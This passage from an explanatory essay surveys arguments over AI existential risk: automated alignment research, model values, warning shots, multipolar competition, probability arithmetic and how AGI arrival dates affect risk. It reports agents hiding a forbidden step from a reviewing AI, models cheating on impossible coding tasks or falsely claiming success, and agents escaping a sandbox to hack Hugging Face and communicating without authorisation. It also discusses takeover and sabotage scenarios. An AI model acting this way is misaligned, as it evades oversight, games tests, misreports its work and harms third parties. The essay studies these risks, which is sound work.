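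Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, made a similar argument in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. He concedes that aligning a superintelligence directly might be extremely difficult, but argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He says they can check its work because the subject is their own field. Leike thinks such a model is in sight. Claude, Anthropic's model, was by then writing almost all of his team's research code.

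Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested a part of this idea that is easy to score, using ten failings that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. Five AI agents worked in parallel on each failing. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants), with the other failings in between. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

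Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours each. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours, at a computing cost of about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a person. The comparison favored the agents, because they tried between 44 and 221 methods for each failing, while the humans couldn't revise theirs after seeing a score. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs, for instance by hiding a forbidden step from the AI that reviewed their code. Even so, this is good evidence that AI can already do useful alignment research when it can check its success against a benchmark.

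No benchmark can measure whether a superintelligence would turn on people. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research on this question could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. They consider a chain of models in which each generation helps to establish that the next is safe. Researchers can't test a dangerous model by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they have to judge what indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, implies about it.

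People are often bad at such judgements, and an AI that learns from their approval will learn to produce work that looks right to them. The remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that reviewers are least likely to notice. A company could then release a misaligned AI despite having extensive and convincing evidence that it is safe. Later experiments usually expose this kind of error in physics, but an error in alignment might not be discovered until it causes a catastrophe.

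Alexander takes seriously the possibility that a misaligned AI could pretend to work on alignment and fail on purpose. But he points out that such an AI would also want its successors to share its aims, so it would have to do good alignment research in secret while giving its developers a fake version. He thinks lie detectors, or rewards for AIs that inform on each other, could plausibly catch it.

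Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is less hopeful about checking the work of an AI that nobody trusts. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to an optimistic philosophy blogger, he compares it to checking a mathematical proof, where a reader who can follow 90% of the proof still doesn't know that it is probably valid.

The order of arrival also depends on whether AI can automate alignment research as fast as it automates capabilities research, a question that *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* raises. Researchers can train a more capable model, measure it and try again, usually without much danger, but the most direct test of a model's alignment is also the most dangerous. Alexander replies that companies are already training AI to do machine learning research, and that some of that skill should transfer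 to alignment.

Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks with no clear measure of success. He suggests ways around the problem, such as letting models try many ideas and then asking them to replicate the most interesting results. These might be enough, but so far the successes of automated alignment research have come on the kind of task where Bowkis and colleagues would expect them.

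### Do current models share human values?

Alexander's other reason for hope is that language models seem friendly. Earlier writers on AI safety worried that nobody could fully explain human values to a machine, but models appear to have learned much about those values from human writing. He also cites research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it behave badly in general. If "good" and "evil" are such broad categories inside a model, training it to be good in some situations may also make it behave better in others.

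The measurements from 2025 are encouraging. Leike relies on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's September 2025 Claude model was much better aligned than the two from May, and its November model was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with the November model. Earlier in the year, Leike was nervous enough about deception and blackmail in AI models to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well".

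His colleague Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned, but he called his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The two have access to much the same evidence about today's models, so optimists and pessimists here differ mostly in how far they expect good behaviour to extend. Leike says that alignment is still on "easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce.

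In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) explains why the good behaviour might not last. He considers generalisation the fundamental challenge, because smarter models will face situations less and less like the ones in their training, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of what they will do there. He gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

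Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the model before it, but he is unsure whether alignment will improve fast enough to keep ahead of intelligence. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly finds that more capable models are better aligned, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Some failures remain very common under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Few users give a model an impossible task, but a researcher working on aligning superintelligence might do so without knowing it.

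Harms thinks current models only look aligned because they are too weak to do much damage. He argues that training on human approval teaches a model to say what its judges like, so a model judged by slaveholders would have learned to argue for slavery. A reader replied that AI doesn't need to have solved ethics, only to act well in its job and avoid irreversible mistakes. Harms partly accepted this, but he wants a higher standard for AI than for humans because he isn't confident that AI will stay out of positions of great power. The disagreement comes down to whether people will still be able to correct an AI when they discover flaws in its values. If they can, fairly good values are probably enough.

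Some optimists expect an AI's intelligence to fix its bad values. One is Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist and podcaster who said in 2025 that superintelligence might arrive as early as 2026. In *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (Shapira 2026), he finds it absurd that such a wise AI could inspect its own workings but be unable to drop a desire to make paperclips. The AI may well be able to drop it, but it would need a reason to, and an AI that cares only about paperclips would predict that changing its aims leads to fewer paperclips.

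### Would a smaller disaster be warning enough?

People might also survive a misaligned AI because an earlier one frightens them into action. Alexander calls such an event a warning shot, which he defines as an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people about AI safety as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 scared them about terrorism. He gives a 50% chance that one happens before the point of no return.

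A clever AI with bad aims may attack before it is sure to win. Alexander notes that most AIs will be replaced by a newer model long before then, so a desperate attempt could be the best option they ever have. Some may also be erratic enough to attack for no good reason. These early attacks might not happen, though, because people may be slow to let AI run anything dangerous, and a superintelligence that knows how to wait could appear in a laboratory before a less capable system has had the chance to cause a disaster. If an attack does little damage, the company responsible can call it a bug.

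The Hugging Face breach is a partial test. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's account that an agent running on several of its models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a benchmark. Senator Josh Hawley later wrote that more than 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged 70,000 messages and files, according to The Blaze's *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then reported breaches by their own agents.

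Dozens of organisations responded by demanding an investigation, and two members of Congress introduced a bill to make developers build "kill switches" into their models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* that Hawley, a Republican, had opened an inquiry and that Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had sent OpenAI his own questions. Dario Amodei cited the incident when he called for slower development.

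The Senate held a hearing ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. The main federal program for testing new models, which President Trump had ordered in June, relied on companies to volunteer.

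The breach was far too small to count as a warning shot by Alexander's definition, so a weak response to it doesn't prove people would ignore a real one. The breach does make one part of the optimistic story more believable, since these agents misbehaved conspicuously when they had no prospect of overpowering anybody. It is harder to guess what governments would do after something worse. Harms was replying to the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 60% chance that people would shut down a misaligned superintelligence after a near miss. Harms calls this insanely overconfident, because people would have to notice the danger, unite against it, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less permanently. He thinks governments would be more likely to close civilian projects and put huge resources into state-controlled ones, racing other nations to build superintelligence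 first.

### Many AIs and many owners

Perhaps no single AI will ever be able to take over, because too many others will stand in its way. Gleave (2025), in *AI in 2025*, describes an AI ecosystem that already had no single dominant developer. Alexander can imagine a broad coalition of AI companies, investors and suppliers that keeps existing political and economic institutions in place because its members would all rather trade than fight for control.

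Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI as @8teAPi, makes an extreme version of this argument. In November 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he expects AI to start improving itself within a year and that it may already be smarter than any individual human. Yet he put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He sees AI as a multiplayer game in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single system can take control of the future. He compares stories in which AI rapidly transforms the planet on its own to stories about perpetual motion machines.

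Narayanan is right that intelligence still needs electricity, chips and money. But slow construction is mainly a reason to expect a catastrophe later, and his forecast covers another 24 years. The number of AIs also doesn't show how many of them act independently. Twelve hundred agents running on a few models from one company may share the same faults, and those in the Hugging Face breach worked together. Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate without authorisation.

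Many aligned AIs also won't protect people if attacking is much easier than defending. Harms gives the example of one rogue system that threatens humanity with a weapon capable of killing all organic life. AI may also end up with only a few owners. Pachocki worries that a few people with a large computer could do what once took thousands of experts. Competition makes a sudden takeover by one AI less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome for humans.

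A probability of exactly zero is also hard to defend. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying the old odds by the strength of the new evidence. Zero times any number is zero, so no event could change the estimate of someone who really held this view. Narayanan doesn't seem to hold it that firmly. When Shapira first asked for his p(doom), he answered 0%, then added "maybe 5% on the high end". If he thought there was even a one-in-ten chance that the 5% was correct, his overall estimate would be 0.5%.

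He also gives a 5% chance that by 2050 all humans will have given up their bodies for computer hardware. This is compatible with a zero chance of doom only if people survive the change. Anyone who thinks that copying a mind into a computer kills the original would count this as a 5% chance of extinction.

### Multiplying the ways to be safe

Alexander is reassured by the number of different ways things could go well, since all of them would have to fail for misalignment to cause a catastrophe. An essay from June 2025 assigns each safeguard a probability of failure, multiplies the probabilities, and concludes that AI has a 2.76% chance of dooming humanity by 2040.

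The essay first works through eleven claims that would each undermine the case for doom, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "AI won't try to conquer the universe". This leaves a 30.63% chance of doom. It then multiplies by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom have failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) give very low estimates, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments don't behave as if they expect to die:

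0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0276

The essay calls the last three numbers Bayes factors, but Bayes factors multiply odds rather than probabilities. A probability of 30.63% means odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the three factors and converting the result back to a probability gives 3.8%.

The three pieces of evidence also overlap, which is a larger problem. Superforecasters know that past predictions of doom were wrong, which is probably one reason their estimates are low. They can also see that AI developers are continuing their work. If their opinion already reflects both facts, only the factor of 0.2 should apply, and the answer is 8.1%, almost three times the published figure. Even the 0.2 may be too large a reduction, because it came from a study that deliberately recruited forecasters sceptical about AI risk.

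Safeguards can overlap in the same way. Bentham's Bulldog gets 2.6% by multiplying the chances that five of them fail:

| Safeguard | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligence | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align it | 30% |
| Further research solves alignment | 30% |
| People shut it down after a warning | 40% |
| It is unable to defeat humanity | 80% |

Multiplying the figures is correct if each one assumes that every earlier safeguard has already failed, and Bentham's Bulldog says that his do. Harms doubts that he made this adjustment. For example, one argument that further research will succeed is that developers can shape a model's drives through reinforcement learning, but by that stage this kind of training has already failed.

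The adjustment can be large. Suppose there is a 25% chance that alignment is hard, and that ordinary training and further research each have a 90% chance of failing if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each then has a 30% chance of failing overall, as in the table. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that further research also fails rises to 70%.

Now suppose that hard-to-align AIs are also better at hiding their aims, so that attempts to shut them down fail 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the easy kind. The average is again the 40% in the table. The totals change a great deal:

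| Assumption | Both alignment safeguards fail | Shutdown also fails | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 9% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| The alignment failures share a cause | 21% | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| Shutdown shares it too | 21% | 17.4% | 12.5% |

Each safeguard has the same average chance of failing in every row, so someone who estimated these chances one at a time could not tell which row was right.

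The list can also be incomplete. Harms points out that an aligned AI might help its owners do something horrific. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of such misuse at 8%, three times the risk he gets from his five stages.

Multiplying probabilities can exaggerate risk just as easily. Harms describes someone who splits the next century into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. Each number sounds optimistic, but together they imply a 63% chance of doom. An estimate of p(doom) tends to be low when it is built from a long list of safeguards and high when it is built from a long list of dangers, unless the forecaster adjusts each probability to account for the earlier ones.

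Alexander's reasons for optimism are linked, mainly by the speed of AI progress. If AI improves itself very quickly after AGI, alignment researchers will have less time to use it before it becomes dangerous, and people will have fewer chances to see warning signs in weaker systems. One developer might also pull far ahead of the rest. A forecaster who treats these problems as independent will underestimate how likely they are to happen together.

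## Does earlier arrival make catastrophe more likely?

Most forecasters who have put numbers on this question think that catastrophe is more likely if AGI arrives early, but they disagree widely about how much the date matters. To see how the date affects total risk, we can divide the future into periods, multiply the probability that AI arrives in each period by the risk given that arrival, and add up the results:

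Total risk = Σ P(AI arrives in the period) × P(catastrophe, given that arrival)

A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI never arrives should make the probabilities of the possible arrival dates add up to 90%, because AI that never arrives can't cause a catastrophe.

The forecaster Eli Lifland worked through this sum in September 2022. He knew of no survey that had asked how AI risk varies with the arrival date, so in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022) he invited readers of two online forums to estimate the risk for five arrival periods. His own answers were:

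| AGI arrives | Probability of arrival | Risk given arrival | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2029 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040–2059 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2060 or later | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

Lifland had started with an overall guess of about 50% and used the sum to check that his more detailed guesses agreed with it. He considered arrivals after 2060 the safest, but they contributed the most to his total because he thought AGI was more likely to arrive then than in any other period. These figures are now out of date, since the first period has passed without AGI and Lifland has changed his forecast of when AGI will arrive.

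### What shorter timelines do to the total

Suppose we keep Lifland's estimates of the risk if AGI arrives in each period, but give AGI much earlier dates, with a 50% chance of arrival in 2025–2029, 35% in the 2030s, 10% in 2040–2059 and 5% later. His total risk estimate then rises from about 50% to about 57%.

Other respondents in the thread thought the date mattered more, or thought the risk was much lower whatever the date. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, Ryan Greenblatt and Katja Grace, who leads large surveys of AI researchers. The table applies both sets of dates to their answers and to those of a participant who posts as tamera. Apart from Lifland's 50%, the totals are calculated from the answers in the thread, and the forecasters did not publish them.

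| | Risk if AGI arrives 2025–2029 | 2030–2039 | 2040–2059 | 2060 or later | Total with Lifland's 2022 dates | Total with earlier dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 61% | 79% |
| Lifland | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 50% | 57% |
| Greenblatt | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% | 35% | 45% |
| tamera | 67% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 29% | 54% |
| Grace | 12% | 11% | 8% | 4% | 8% | 11% |

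(The totals with Lifland's dates also include the 1% chance of an arrival before 2025. Kokotajlo gave a risk of 95% for that period. Grace gave no figure, but any answer would change her total by less than one point.)

If AGI is certain to arrive eventually, a person's total risk estimate is a weighted average of their estimates for AGI arriving in different periods, so it can't fall outside the range of those estimates. Changing the expected arrival date couldn't raise Grace's total above 12%, unless her estimate for arrival before 2025 was higher, or lower Lifland's below 45%. Even if Grace were sure AGI would arrive in 2027 and Kokotajlo were sure it would arrive in 2070, his total would be more than four times hers.

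In Lifland's original calculation, AGI that arrives before 2030 accounts for about 5 percentage points of risk. With the earlier dates, it accounts for 30 points, but the total rises by only six. The catastrophe might come some years after AGI arrives, but someone who adopts the earlier dates should still be far more worried about the next decade and only slightly more worried overall.

A few participants thought catastrophe was more likely if AGI arrived later. Matthew van der Merwe gave a risk of 36% if it arrived in 2025–2029 and 63% if it arrived after 2060. Someone posting as sbowman gave 18% and 45% for the same periods, and with sbowman's answers the earlier dates lower the total risk from 32% to 20%. One reader pointed out that the thread did not define AGI, so it is hard to know how much of the variation reflects different ideas of what AGI is.

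Lifland's exercise became a Metaculus question in October 2022, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* In late 2025, the group forecast of existential risk was 50% if AGI arrived before 2025 or in 2025–2029, 28% if it arrived in the 2030s, 16% in 2040–2059 and 15% in 2060–2099. Combining these figures with Lifland's dates gives a total risk of 22%, and combining them with the earlier dates gives 37%.

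The downward slope is probably more informative than the individual percentages. AGI can first arrive in only one of the five periods, so the forecasts for the other four can never be tested, and the question isn't due to resolve until 2125. The forecast for arrivals before 2025 was still 50% almost a year after that period ended, which suggests that forecasters had little reason to revisit it. Even the lowest of the five figures is more than seven times the 2% that Metaculus forecasters gave for AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The two questions differ, since an existential catastrophe need not kill that many people and AGI might not arrive by 2100, but the people who answered this question may also be more worried than those who answered the other one.

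### What extra time could provide

Lifland's explanation of his figures shows why he expected a fairly gentle slope. He divided his 50% chance of success into three parts. In 10% of futures, alignment is fairly easy and ordinary safety efforts are enough. In another 20%, researchers solve it through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AIs and not much from governments. In a further 20%, they also need governments and companies to slow down, to allow a long time for studying systems that are useful but not yet dangerous enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

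Extra time hardly matters if alignment is easy. Lifland thought it mattered most in futures where the outcome depends on technical work, mainly because the AI safety field could grow. He was unsure whether extra years would make coordination easier or harder. If AI arrived later, there would probably be more warning shots, but the leading developers by then might not care about alignment. He guessed that the net effect was slightly positive.

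*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a stronger case that more time lowers the risk. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and concludes that AI takeover is quite likely less probable in the later ones. In the 2035 world, researchers would have eight more years to make progress in relevant fields, perhaps with help from AI at its current level. Governments would have had time to get used to AI, whereas in the 2027 world the US government has made no major investment in AI safety research and no binding international agreement covers the most powerful systems.

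With more time, the safety field could also be much larger. *Are short timelines actually bad?*, a forum post from 2023, cites an estimate that the number of technical AI safety researchers was growing by 28% a year. At that rate, the field would be seven times as large after eight years. But the growth might not last, and the post also raises the question of how much of it depends on people believing that AGI is near. If AGI were clearly decades away, fewer people would work on making it safe.

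*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates how much delay reduces the risk. It puts the risk of catastrophe from a superintelligence built in 2022 at 50%. That is between Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for the whole century and the 90% or more that the paper considers plausible if nobody had worked on alignment. The paper then assumes that each further year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. It calls both numbers very uncertain, and the linear decline is a guess. Research might produce quick gains at first and then slow down, or become more useful as the design of the first superintelligence becomes clearer.

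The answers in the thread also imply that later arrival makes catastrophe less likely, but they differ roughly tenfold on how much each year of delay lowers the risk. Between the midpoints of the 2025–2029 and 2040–2059 periods, Kokotajlo's estimate falls by about 1.8 percentage points a year, the Metaculus forecast by 1.5, Lifland's estimate by 0.4 and Grace's by 0.2.

If an aligned superintelligence would protect people from other dangers, a later arrival leaves them exposed for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Ord's estimates to compare this added risk with the benefit of more time for alignment research. Asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics together add about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, around 1/300 of the assumed reduction in risk from a year of alignment research. The paper puts the combined risk from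 other new technologies, such as engineered viruses, much higher, at about 8% this century, which is close to Ord's figure for AI. It suggests that speeding up superintelligence might be worthwhile if these technologies turned out to be more dangerous than AI.

Comparing totals for the century is misleading here, because the harm from a year's delay depends on the risk in that year. Spread evenly, 8% a century is about 0.08 percentage points a year, less than half of even Grace's slow rate. Delay would do more harm than good only if the danger from other technologies were concentrated in the next few years, or if extra time for alignment research were almost useless.

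### Is a late takeoff slower or faster?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forethought thinks faster takeoffs are more dangerous because the best safety plans use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones, and these plans fail if each new model is far more capable than the last. People also have less time to notice a problem and respond when takeoff is faster.

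Forethought expects a late takeoff to be slower than an early one. AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips, or helping to produce more chips. Software improvements take effect fastest, and AI will probably automate them first. If they were enough to produce superintelligence, it would arrive early and suddenly. If AI also has to wait for new chip factories, superintelligence will arrive later and the takeoff will be slower. More generally, if every improvement in intelligence is hard to achieve, AI will take longer both to reach human level and to move beyond it.

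OpenAI came to the opposite conclusion in 2023. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. In the text reproduced in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company adds that many of its people thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, partly because an early arrival would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly apply to AI. If AGI arrives after years of cheap chip production, somebody might be able to run a million copies overnight, which would be impossible if AGI needed most of the world's suitable chips.

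The argument depends on how quickly developers would use up the overhang. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023, considers a pause on training large models. If the last stage before superintelligence would otherwise take a couple of years, a pause would shorten researchers' time with advanced systems only if developers used up the spare capacity within months, or a year at most. The post argues that they couldn't do so that quickly, because a pause would also reduce investment in chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field.

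A reader replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. Three new generations of graphics chips, each about four times as fast as the last, would provide 64 times as much computing for the same money. Better algorithms could multiply that by another 64, and budgets that doubled every year would add a factor of eight. The first training run after the pause would then be about 32,000 times as large as the last one before it. The post's author answered that Nvidia plans its production around expected demand, so it would improve its chips more slowly if customers were not allowed to use them. Others pointed out that people would still want chips to run existing models and play video games.

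Much of this disagreement is about the kind of pause. If governments cap only the largest training runs, chips and algorithms will keep improving, and the first run after the cap is lifted could produce a dangerous leap in capability. If they also limit chip production, the leap should be much smaller. We can't infer much from either kind of pause about AGI that arrives late because it is hard to build, since developers would be using the available chips all along.

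Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the overhang argument more completely. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that keeping every chip busy would not guarantee gradual progress. A single AI that needed much of the world's computing power might find better algorithms and chip designs that soon made it possible to run a thousand smarter-than-human AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people. If training takes more computing power than running the finished model, the end of training also frees a lot of hardware to run copies. Yudkowsky and Soares add that Sam Altman undermined his own case by later rushing to build far more computing hardware. His spending makes an early arrival less likely to have the advantage OpenAI claimed for it, though it doesn't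 show that the argument was wrong.

### Fewer developers and more realistic research

The case for an early arrival also depends on who is developing AI. A few companies can agree to slow down more easily than many can, and in 2023 the leading ones were all Western. Cheap hardware would let more developers build dangerous systems, including small teams that can't afford safety staff. Forethought thinks that AI would probably still come from an American company in its 2027 scenario, but that China would be about equally likely to lead by 2045.

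How much this point matters depends on the length of the delay. In a reply to *Are short timelines actually bad?*, one reader argued that Chinese competition matters if the alternative to early AGI is AGI in 30 years, but not if it is AGI in ten. Another worried more about races between companies than between nations, because American companies led China by several years but led one another by much less. That reader considered long timelines with a fast takeoff, the opposite of OpenAI's choice, the safest combination, because a slow takeoff gives competitors more time to push each other into releasing unsafe models.

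Researchers may also learn more from a year with advanced systems than from a decade without them. OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. *Steelmanning OpenAI's Short-Timelines Slow-Takeoff Goal* argues that before the 2020s, nobody was planning for a world in which the most powerful AIs were large language models, so some earlier alignment work may have had little value. If AGI arrives in fifteen years and works in some equally unexpected way, most of the useful research may again happen in the last few years before it arrives.

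*Are short timelines actually bad?* points out that some research, such as studying how neural networks work, can be done on tiny models, and that each result builds on the last, so extra researchers can't replace lost years. By 2023, language models were already sophisticated enough for experiments on deception. An extra decade would therefore have included ten years of work on fairly realistic systems, even if AGI turned out to be different.

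In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) builds a model in which safety improves at a moderate rate before anyone has an AGI-capable system, very rapidly for a brief period once researchers have one to study, and then more and more slowly. For many settings of the model, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He is looking for what is best for people who are already alive, which isn't the same as minimising the risk of catastrophe. He also assumes the burst of progress at the start of the pause, so the model isn't evidence that it will happen. But the model does show how an early AGI could be safer than a late one, if an early developer would hold a finished system for two years and a late developer would release it immediately.

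*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) likewise classifies futures by how much time people have for safety work late in AI development. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and action by the US government might provide one to three. A leading company acting alone might have a lead of two to nine months to use for safety work. With very little support for safety, a small team inside the company would have only limited computing power to work with. Any of these could happen whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2040, though ten years of cooperation would be hard to fit into a short timeline unless governments acted very soon.

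Early AGI might also be easier to align because of how developers currently build AI. Forethought considers this the best argument that earlier arrival is safer. Today's models are trained on human writing, which contains a lot about human values, whereas a system trained only to win strategy games would be much harder to align. The longer AGI takes, the more likely developers are to have switched to another method, which might be better or worse. Forethought still thinks the risk of takeover is lower on longer timelines. That seems more likely to be right, because extra years help in several ways, while the opposite would be true only if current methods happened to be unusually safe.

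Other routes to existential catastrophe may not become less likely with time. Forethought's two authors each estimated the chance that, if AI doesn't take over, fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost all the world's resources. One put it at 24% if AI automates AI research by 2027, 20% for 2035 and 25% for 2045. The other gave about 20%, 14% and 20%. Both worried that a fast, early takeoff would make it easier for a small group to seize power in the United States. For the later dates, they gave more weight to China leading in AI, which they expected to concentrate power more. They call these numbers rough guesses and say they might have ranked the three dates differently on another day. Based on these estimates, someone who counts permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe should expect total risk to fall less with time than the risk of AI takeover does.

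### What a late arrival would reveal

Kokotajlo was surprised by two of his own answers in the 2022 thread. He had often said that people would probably be fine if Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano were right about timelines. Cotra, a researcher who had made a detailed forecast of transformative AI, had recently moved her median date from 2050 to 2040. Kokotajlo wrote that his overall p(doom) would be below 50% if he shared her timelines. Yet he put the risk at 75% for arrivals in the 2030s and 50% for arrivals after 2040. Combining his risk estimates with Lifland's even later dates gives a total of 61%.

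He explained that he expected AGI much sooner than Cotra did, so when he imagined it arriving in 2042, he had to ask why it had taken so long. Cotra might have been right. But he also had to consider stranger possibilities, such as a frightening accident in 2025 leading to a ban on AI that holds for 15 years, until North Korea builds AGI. By then AI would be cheaper to make, there would be a large overhang, and takeoff would be faster. These possibilities made a late arrival look more dangerous to him than to someone who had expected one.

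This means the totals with earlier dates are only a first approximation, because they change the probability of each arrival date but not the risk for each date. Evidence that shortens a person's timelines will often change their view of that risk too. Someone might expect AGI sooner because AI has become very good at improving its own software, which would also be a reason to expect a fast takeoff. Someone else might expect it sooner because companies have doubled their spending on chips, which could have little effect on takeoff speed.

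We also can't directly infer what a deliberate delay would achieve from estimates of risk given an arrival date. If AGI turns out to be hard to build, it may arrive in 2045 with a slow takeoff. If it is easy to build and a treaty holds it back until 2045, people get the same number of extra years, but they may face a fast takeoff on powerful hardware once the treaty ends. Lifland's estimates for the 2040s combine both cases, but a government considering a treaty would need an estimate for the second case alone.

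### Do people with shorter timelines report higher risks?

In February 2026, people attending the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting on catastrophic risk, answered questions about risk and timing. The organisers published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers. The median probability they gave for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

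The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone has put it to use. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2033. Among the 48 who answered an optional question, the median respondent gave it a 25% chance by 2030. About 73% of respondents gave it at least a 50% chance by 2035. Some said they、chose later dates because jobs such as construction and hairdressing would require robots.

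Respondents who gave earlier dates had a weak tendency to give higher risks. The correlation was −0.25, on a scale where −1 would mean that the risk estimates fall in a perfectly straight line as the dates get later and 0 would mean no linear relationship. A straight-line relationship with the dates therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates (the square of the correlation). If the 59 respondents were a random sample from a larger group, the correlation in that group could plausibly be between about −0.48 and just above zero.

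The survey compared different people, each of whom gave one date and one risk. It did not ask any of them how their risk estimate would change if AGI came earlier or later, so it does not show that the arrival date has little effect on risk. The thread's figures show how a pattern across people can differ from what each person believes. Suppose that Grace were certain AGI would arrive in 2025–2029, Greenblatt in the 2030s and Kokotajlo in 2040–2059. They would report total risks of 12%, 41% and 50%. Later dates would go with higher risks, even though each of the three thinks a later arrival is safer.

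A negative correlation could also appear even if nobody thought the date itself affected the risk. People who believe intelligence is fairly simple to build might expect AGI soon and also expect it to become uncontrollable, whatever year it arrived. The survey question's 2100 deadline could also contribute, since people with very late dates must allow for the possibility that AGI won't arrive by then. This can't explain much here, because the latest median date anyone gave was 2045.

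The respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One did not count a future as human disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like us existed. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Differences like these change the risk estimates for reasons unrelated to timing, which makes any relationship between risk and timing harder to see.

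Several people criticised the choice of respondents when the organisers published the results. One thought the guests came mostly from one group of closely connected organisations and represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. Another listed groups with different outlooks, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of these groups were decently represented. The organiser accepted that the guests shared a focus on existential risk, but thought the critics overstated how much the meeting's reading material had influenced the guests' answers.

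The blogger titotal pointed out that a meeting of AI safety leaders selects for short timelines as well as high risk estimates, because people who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of preventing disasters from it. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 and puts the risk at 1% has little reason to attend. If many such people had answered the survey, it would have had far more late dates paired with low risks, and the correlation would probably have been more strongly negative.

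## How do forecasters who fear a takeover within a few years reach their figures?

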